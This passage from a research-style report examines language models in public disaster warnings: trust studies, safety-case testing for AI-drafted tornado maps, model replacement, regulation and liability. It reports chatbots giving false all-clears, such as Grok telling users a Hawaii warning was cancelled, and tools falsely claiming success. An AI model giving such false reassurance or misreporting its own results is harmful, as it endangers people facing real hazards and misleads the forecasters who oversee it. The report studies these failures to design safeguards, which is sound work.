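Bittle reports that emergency managers often write alerts full of jargon and aren't very good at communicating quickly with the public. A language model might write clearer alerts, but they would help only if people took them seriously.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted both more when the two agreed. When the warnings conflicted, they tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

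That tendency would protect people from a chatbot's false reassurance only if they had also seen the official alert. Even then, it might not have helped in Hawaii, where Grok said that officials had cancelled the warning. A user could have taken that as an update to the official message rather than a contradiction of it.

People responded more favourably to AI in a University of Texas study reported by Texas Connect, often finding emergency messages written by AI more credible than those written by humans. The AI messages also caused more concern, while the human ones made people feel safer. The researchers point out that people who feel safe may not prepare. However, more concern is useful only if the danger justifies it, and it may not lead people to leave a flood zone.

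By contrast, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* reports that readers preferred statements written by people. Most of the readers were university students, and the company was fictional, so this is weak evidence about tornado warnings.

The results may differ because the experiments tested different things. The Chinese participants compared AI with the government as the source of a warning. If a language model drafts an alert and the National Weather Service issues it, the alert still comes from the government, so distrust of AI as a source might not apply.

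People may also not know that AI wrote what they are reading. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar describes experiments with more than 1,300 Americans, most of whom didn't consider that a message such as an emailed apology might be AI-generated. If the same is true of emergency alerts, studies that tell participants whether AI wrote an alert could exaggerate how much distrust AI would cause in practice. People might still react badly if they later learned that AI had written an alert, especially a wrong one. *To run or not to run* sets out an experiment on this question, in which 420 people from a disaster-prone community see a hurricane alert from either AI or a human, with or without a mistake.

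No survey appears to have measured how many people consult chatbots during a disaster. A useful survey would also record whether they had already received an official alert, because asking a chatbot to explain an alert is less dangerous than asking it whether there is one.

### When distrust does the harm

Telling people not to rely too much on AI can lead to deaths if the AI forecasts better than they do. Suppose a system flags 40 storms that forecasters would have let pass, and 10 of them produce tornadoes, which is the same false alarm ratio as today's tornado warnings. Count protecting against a storm as a loss of 1 and a tornado without protection as a loss of 20. Warning for all 40 storms then saves 190 on the 10 tornadoes and wastes 30 on the false alarms. Forecasters who reject all 40 because they don't trust the system give up a net saving of 160.

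Needlessly spending half an hour in a basement is a much less serious mistake than ignoring a real tornado. So when an AI alert only adds a warning, trusting it too little is usually worse than trusting it too much, while the reverse is true when the AI gives an all-clear. Advice to "be sceptical of AI" doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it could make people dismiss a correct alert as well as a false all-clear.

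Distrust can also spread to official messages. Beaty warns that once people know about realistic fakes, they may dismiss real evidence or hesitate when a genuine warning arrives. No one knows how often this has happened in a disaster, but hesitating for a few minutes would have used up most of the notice St. Louis had.

### What the remedies have achieved

Showing professionals a tool's past accuracy is the best-supported way to change their trust in it, and raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters in Cains and colleagues' study. But a remedy for misplaced reliance also has to lower trust in a bad tool. Researchers could test this by showing forecasters the records of a good and a bad system, then measuring whether they follow the good one more and the bad one less. Byun and Wilder's theory gives some reason to expect a benefit, because a track record reduces the uncertainty that makes it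 hard to gain from an AI. The record has to cover the same hazard, since a good score on ordinary days is weak evidence of accuracy in tornado outbreaks.

Asking forecasters to record their own judgement before they see the AI's would let a service measure how much they rely on it. It might also keep them in practice and stop them from using the AI's answer as a starting point, but no one appears to have measured its effect on hazard forecasts. It can't remove errors that come from data the forecasters and the AI share. The added delay would hardly matter for an outlook issued a day ahead, but the St. Louis warning came seven minutes before the tornado, and a separate judgement that took two minutes would have used up more than a quarter of that time.

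The students in Bolton and Katok's study bought worthwhile protection far more often when they saw the probability than when they saw only advice. But those probabilities were accurate. If a language model put a 10% risk at 2%, showing people that number would encourage them to skip protection worth buying.

General disclaimers have worked poorly. In the experiment McVerry describes, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong didn't reduce trust in the false answers. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* reports that telling the model to admit it couldn't see alerts didn't help either.

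A button that let users check the answer worked better, but only for those who clicked it, some of whom may have been more suspicious to begin with. Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the results can't show whether checking would also have made people doubt a correct answer. In a storm, such a button could open the official alert for the user's location, though slightly more than half of people didn't check when Liao and Sundar gave them the option.

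## The evidence needed before a language model informs public warnings

No single test gives a weather service enough evidence to decide whether to let a language model help with warnings. A model could draw accurate maps on most days and still fail whenever a data feed goes down. Safety engineers handle such decisions by writing an assurance case, or safety case, which sets out what must be true for a use to be safe and the reasons to believe it. The method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

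### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about a particular system in a particular use, such as "the system reports missing weather data". The evidence might be that it reported all 300 faults in a trial. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, here because the 300 faults resemble those in the office's own data feeds. A defeater is anything that would break the argument. For example, if engineers made all 300 faults by deleting files, but most real faults are old files with new names, the claim may be false even though the test result is accurate.

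Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim, without an argument connecting them. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case serves only to approve a decision already made. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. A safety case should likewise begin when the system is being designed and stay open to revision until the system is retired.

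A language model can now write a convincing assurance case, so a well-written document no longer shows that anyone understands the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the person who makes the decision. That person should be able to explain the case, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it, and should list what they don't understand. For tornado maps, an examiner could ask the official in charge to predict how the draft map will change if the evening's balloon measurements are missing, then run the model without them to check. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company, but haven't yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

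### An assurance case for tornado maps

Suppose that each morning a fixed version of a language model reads the latest run of a physical weather model and drafts a map of the day's tornado risk. A forecaster at the Storm Prediction Center can change or discard the draft, and only the forecaster's map goes to the public. The overall claim is that these drafts improve the center's outlooks without making them more likely to miss an outbreak. That claim depends on six narrower claims, all of which must hold. The pass marks below are proposals, not an agency's standards.

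| Claim | Pass mark | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drafts improve on existing guidance | Higher Brier skill score than the best automatic guidance, with error bars that exclude zero improvement | Several hundred days, with at least 20 separate outbreaks |
| The probabilities are calibrated on dangerous and quiet days | Tornado frequency falls within each risk band's range, in both groups of days | The same days, sorted by the danger visible beforehand |
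| Repeated runs agree | No city moves by more than one risk band in 95% of pairs of runs | 30 runs on each of 40 days, half of them dangerous |
| The system reports missing or corrupted data | No missed fault, and false reports on under 2% of intact inputs | 300 damaged inputs and 300 intact ones |
| Forecasters do better with the drafts | Better average score, and no more missed outbreaks | At least one full season, with several forecasters |
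| Staff catch failures and can reverse them | A correct map goes out on time in every drill | 30 unannounced drills |

The first claim needs a comparison with the automatic products that forecasters already have, which AgentCaster lacked. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison as a separate type of safety argument from directly asserting that a system is safe. To pass, the model must show some improvement over existing guidance, but not a fixed amount. Requiring a 5% better Brier score could be too strict, since the skilled forecaster in the earlier example of 20 tornadoes in 1,000 occasions beat the base rate by only 4%. The claim fails if a simple formula applied to the same data does as well, or if the improvement disappears when evaluators leave out the outbreak the model forecast best.

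Evaluators can easily misjudge calibration if they pick out the outbreak days afterwards. Suppose a model gives a region a 10% chance of a tornado on each of 100 days, and tornadoes occur on 10 of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they look far too low if evaluators count only those 10 days and too high if they count only the other 90. A fair test groups the days by information available to the model in advance, such as the strength of the rotating storms in the physical model's run.

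Chen grouped days by outcome, which penalised the Storm Prediction Center for marking any risk on a day that turned out quiet, even though an honest 2% forecast should usually be followed by a quiet day. The calibration claim fails if the model overstates the risk on quiet days and understates it on dangerous ones, even if the errors cancel overall. The claim also can't cover risk levels that never came up, such as the 45% and 60% bands, which none of Chen's true maps reached. If a draft uses those bands, the software should tell the forecaster that the model has no track record at those levels.

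A single run each day can't show how much the map varies by chance. If a model badly misplaces the danger in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all miss the problem, but only a 4% chance that 30 runs will. The test has to include dangerous days, because CHA-Flood's repeated runs agreed perfectly for some floods and poorly for others. Even if all 30 runs agree, they can all put the danger in the wrong state. Matching runs also don't show that the model is consistent if they match only because the software stored the first answer and reused it.

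On any day of the year, testers can check how a system handles bad data by damaging good inputs. They can remove an hour, substitute yesterday's run, switch units or pass on an empty list as if the feed had worked. They also have to mix in intact inputs, because a system that flagged every input would catch every fault. A structured format for reporting evidence may help more than telling the system to be open about failures. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* cites a study of failing software tools in which such a format cut false claims of success to 0.8%.

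Ordinary software should check each file's time and size before the language model sees it, and raise an alarm when no usable map appears. In AgentCaster, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a valid map on only 16 of the 40 days. These checks are most likely to fail on a fault that nobody anticipated, like the test tsunami warnings that Fadurudeen's system mistook for real ones.

To test whether the model's drafts help forecasters, a computer could randomly choose each day which of two forecasters sees the draft. Both would have the same data and deadline, and neither would see the other's map. Each forecaster should see the draft on about half the days, so that a difference in skill between them isn't mistaken for an effect of the draft. The experiment has to continue after the system enters use, because a benefit in the first month, when people check every draft closely, might disappear by the second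 season.

Finally, staff have to practise for failure. In a training room, a supervisor disconnects the language model or swaps its draft for a faulty one, and records whether staff still issue a correct map on time. St. Louis discovered only after its tornado that one of the siren buttons was broken. Even after 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. An office can't claim to be ready for a failure if its backup depends on the same supplier as the model, or if staff are out of practice at drawing the map themselves. Some harm is also irreversible, because people may have relied on a faulty map for hours before it is withdrawn.

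### From old storms to limited use

The tests that take the least effort should come first, because they can rule out a poor system before it takes up forecasters' time. The first would be a hindcast on days after the model's training data ended, with web search switched off so that the model can't look up the tornadoes. The usable period may be short. If the training data end in January and the supplier releases the model in July, testers have one spring of unseen storms, but if the data end in June and the release comes in December, they have no spring to test on. Testers can check the stated end date by asking the model about tornadoes from around that time.

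A hindcast can show within days whether repeated runs agree and whether the system detects damaged data. It is weaker evidence of forecasting skill, so the next stage is to register forecasts before the outcomes exist, as earthquake researchers do. The registration should cover both the model and the software around it. Xu and colleagues cite a small audit of 12 benchmark papers that found gaps in their disclosures, including missing details about such software.

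In shadow operation, the system runs in the weather office on live data and to real deadlines, but the forecasters who issue the outlooks don't see its maps. This stage adds to the record of accuracy and reveals outages, clashes with other software, and delays that a researcher could tolerate but that would hold up a forecaster with an outlook due. Because the forecasters don't see the system's drafts, this stage can't show whether the drafts help them. The randomised experiment therefore has to run separately, for instance at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where practice forecasts don't affect the public.

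Limited use could begin on one shift, with the existing procedure still staffed as a fallback. The agency should decide in advance what would end the trial, such as an outbreak that the draft omitted and the forecaster then missed. Restricting the trial to quiet days would produce no evidence about outbreaks, and staff might come to trust the drafts based on days when little was at stake.

With one spring for registered forecasts, another for shadow operation and a third for limited use, the process would take about three years.

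### When the supplier replaces the model

Frontier models don't stay current for three years. In 2025, the newest model in AgentCaster was GPT-5. By September 2026, only one spring tornado season later, Yang and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra on floods. A service can also be interrupted for reasons unrelated to the technology. Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the agency's translation contract expired in March 2025 and the service lapsed briefly until the agency signed a revised contract.

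A weather service can freeze the version of the model it tested. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the service can run a copy on its own computers indefinitely. Otherwise it needs a contract that keeps the tested version available. Freezing the model keeps the test results relevant, but the model falls behind newer ones, and the service still has to retest it when the physical weather model that feeds it changes. Even with a frozen model, the service should have the system redraw its map for the same past day every morning. If the map falls outside the range of earlier runs, something in the system has changed.

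Another answer is to retest each new version on a fixed archive of past cases. This can be very cheap. All 585 model calls in the main replay of weather alerts cost Fadurudeen $4.73. Running the old and new versions on the same days also saves data, because both face the same easy and difficult weather. If each version's daily score has a standard deviation of s and the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, then

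variance of the daily difference = 2s²(1 − r)

If the two versions' daily scores have a correlation of 0.9, testing both on the same days cuts the variance of the difference between their average scores to a tenth of what it would be on different days, so the agency needs a tenth as many days for the same precision.

Records of old storms end up in the training data of new models, so the agency has to keep adding recent days to its tests and stop relying on old ones. It should also compare each new version with both the original pass marks and its predecessor, because small losses can add up. If the rules let each replacement be up to 2% worse than the last, five replacements could leave the drafts nearly 10% worse. Two versions that perform equally well on 200 ordinary days may still fail differently in a rare outbreak.

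The agency can also confine the language model to steps that people or ordinary programs can check. Yang and colleagues built CHA-Flood this way. Each step has written rules, and fixed programs do all the hydrological calculations, so the language model never validates its own numbers. For tornadoes, a specialised network could calculate the probabilities while the language model looked for problems, such as a physical model that had already put the morning's storms in the wrong place. If the language model were then replaced by a worse one, the new model could write misleading notes but couldn't change the risk area.

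That protection also prevents a better language model from improving the map. But it may make the language model easier to replace, since the five in CHA-Flood's main comparison performed about equally well.

For tornado maps, the agency would probably do best to have a fixed program calculate the probabilities, freeze the language model through the spring, and run a possible replacement beside it in shadow operation until autumn. Suppliers could make this easier by providing a safety case for the frontier model itself, which customers could build into their own. According to Barrett and colleagues, customers would benefit from this, but developers don't currently provide it.

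### How the tests change with the task

Drawing the map is the hardest of the four parts to test, because only new tornadoes provide fully clean evidence.

| Part | What the main test compares | Can past events supply the cases? | Who can catch an error in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making the forecast | Probabilities with outcomes | Only those after the training data ended | The forecaster |
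| Directing a physical model | Settings and steps with an expert's | Yes, for checking the steps | An expert who reviews the run |
| Writing or translating warnings | Each place, time and instruction with the original | Yes | A forecaster or bilingual reviewer, if there is time |
| Answering the public | Each answer with the alerts in force | Only if someone saved the information at the time | Usually nobody |

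When a language model is tested on translating old warnings, it matters little whether its training data covered the storms, because each translation has to match an existing text. A service could test a new version on thousands of old warnings within weeks, which makes replacing the model manageable. A translation that names the wrong place or omits an instruction should fail, however well it reads.

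When a language model directs a flood model, evaluators have to check both the steps it takes and the resulting forecast. According to Smart Water Magazine, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, has guidelines for checking forecasts of river flow at particular locations. A forecast could score well under such guidelines even if the language model had used the wrong date, as long as the error had little effect on that week's result.

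Researchers who test public chatbots have to prepare before the storm and record alerts as they appear, because the National Weather Service's data feed supplies only current and recent alerts. A public chatbot also has no forecaster as a fallback, so a safer design would show the official alert word for word.

### What the rules cover

Official bodies already expect early warning systems to use language models. Slides from a December 2025 workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2025) list agents that combine predictive models with language models among the tools for early warning, and place the tools at different levels of maturity.

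WMO's rules are clearer about who should issue a warning than about how to prepare one. The *Technical Regulations* (2023, updated April 2025) recommend that warnings meant to protect life and property come from bodies with a government mandate, but a recommended practice is weaker than the document's standard practices. The regulations also recommend a quality management system and regular checks of forecasters' competence, but the section on public weather services doesn't mention AI.

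In October 2025, members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) approved a new section of its Technical Regulations on early warning services. WMO says the section is meant to set minimum requirements for all members, with warnings from a single official voice. Secretary-General Saulo (2026) announced its publication in a July 2026 letter to members, *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*. The letter highlights a common digital format for alerts and a register of the authorities that issue them, but doesn't mention AI.

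The same congress addressed AI in separate resolutions. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), the resolutions state that AI must complement existing methods, not replace them. They also state that AI still has considerable difficulty with dangerous local weather and floods, and that developers must solve these problems and show in tests that they have done so before operational use. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* calls for rigorous verification across regions and types of event, and leaves human experts responsible for evaluating the output. None of these statements specifies the score a model must reach, and WMO's expert bodies are still developing methods for comparing AI with physical models.

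The US National Weather Service doesn't prohibit AI in public material, and it has general policies for new products. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products and that it tests products rigorously before regular use. He thought the missing label on the Missoula map was an oversight. An agency policy directive also gives guidance on documenting products and inviting comments on them.

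The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced websites that show how accurate the agency's specialised AI weather models are. A language model that drafts outlooks could have the same kind of public record. The title page of the agency's *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also discloses that generative AI helped to produce the document and that people reviewed all the AI's contributions.

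The Geological Survey, which handles earthquakes, is part of the Department of the Interior, whose *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) supplements a 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21. The memorandum requires federal agencies to test AI before use and monitor it afterwards when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's safety. A weather service could argue that a draft map isn't a principal basis if a forecaster can change every line of it, but that argument would be weaker if records showed that forecasters rarely made changes.

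The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on the uses that its Annex III lists as high-risk. The list doesn't name weather, flood or earthquake warnings. Its nearest entries cover safety components in the running of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity, and systems that sort emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching emergency services. A language model that drafts a tornado map for a forecaster probably falls outside the list, but one that ranks flooded streets for rescue crews is probably covered.

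The Act also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A flood warning written by AI and issued without human review could therefore need a label. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied proposals to simplify how the Act takes effect, so the duties and their dates may differ from those in the original text.

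### Who is liable

A government mandate to issue warnings doesn't settle who pays when a wrong one leads to deaths. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence, but the law excludes claims over policy judgements and claims based on misrepresentation. In 1986 a federal appeals court relied on the policy exclusion when it overturned an award to the families of fishermen who had died in a storm. The families had blamed the government for failing to repair a weather buoy. A choice to use a language model might get similar protection, though a careless mistake in running it might not. A claim against the model's supplier would raise different questions, including what the supplier had promised in its contract. No court appears to have ruled on a language model's role in a public warning.

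In the European Union, a new directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, though, so lawyers could argue over whether a chatbot's false all-clear is a software defect or just wrong information.

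Officials can also face criminal charges for what they tell the public, as the L'Aquila case showed. An official who repeated a chatbot's reassurance couldn't assume that the developer would be blamed instead. An assurance case wouldn't prevent a prosecution, but it would record who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time.

### Where no good warning service exists

Three years of testing is easier to defend in a country that already has good warnings. WMO (2025) describes 62 assessments in which half of the countries had only basic capacity to monitor and forecast hazards, and another 16% had less. Disaster mortality is six times higher in countries with limited warning systems, though weaker buildings and fewer hospitals may explain part of that difference. Someone who gets no official warning could still benefit greatly from an imperfect one on their phone, and each year of testing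 delays that benefit.

How much is lost by delaying release depends on how likely the system is to do harm. Suppose it would prevent 50 deaths a year if it worked, but has a 30% chance of a hidden fault that would make it cause 80 deaths a year instead. Releasing it at once would prevent an average of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80 = 11 deaths a year. Those 11 would not be prevented during a one-year test, but if the test reliably found the fault, the average afterwards would be 0.7 × 50 = 35 a year. The extra 24 a year would make up for the delay in less than six months.

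If the chance of a fault is 10%, immediate release would prevent 37 deaths a year, and testing first would raise this to only 45. It would then take more than four and a half years to make up for the delay. Both calculations assume that nobody would notice the fault during use. If people would notice it within weeks, the case for a long test is even weaker.

The objection is therefore strong for systems whose faults are unlikely or easy to see. On the evidence so far, a false all-clear is neither unlikely nor easy to see, and it may go unrecorded in places with few gauges and no forecaster on duty. A weak existing service does lower the standard, because the system only has to beat what people have now, not the Storm Prediction Center. But the evidence still has to come from similar places. A good record in English in Oklahoma would be weak evidence of how well the system would work in a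 village in Malawi. WMO warns that AI models may do worse where observations are sparse. Language models also translate poorly into many languages with little written material online.

Testing and use can also overlap. In a pilot project in Malawi, forecasters run a high-resolution AI weather model from Norway and compare its output with their existing forecasts. WMO reports that the project has improved forecasts. The model is specialised and local forecasters are in charge, so its success is not evidence for using an unsupervised chatbot. A language model could start in a similar way, by suggesting extra alerts to the national weather service without being able to cancel alerts or tell people they are safe. Most of its mistakes would then be false alarms, which forecasters could count from the first rainy season.
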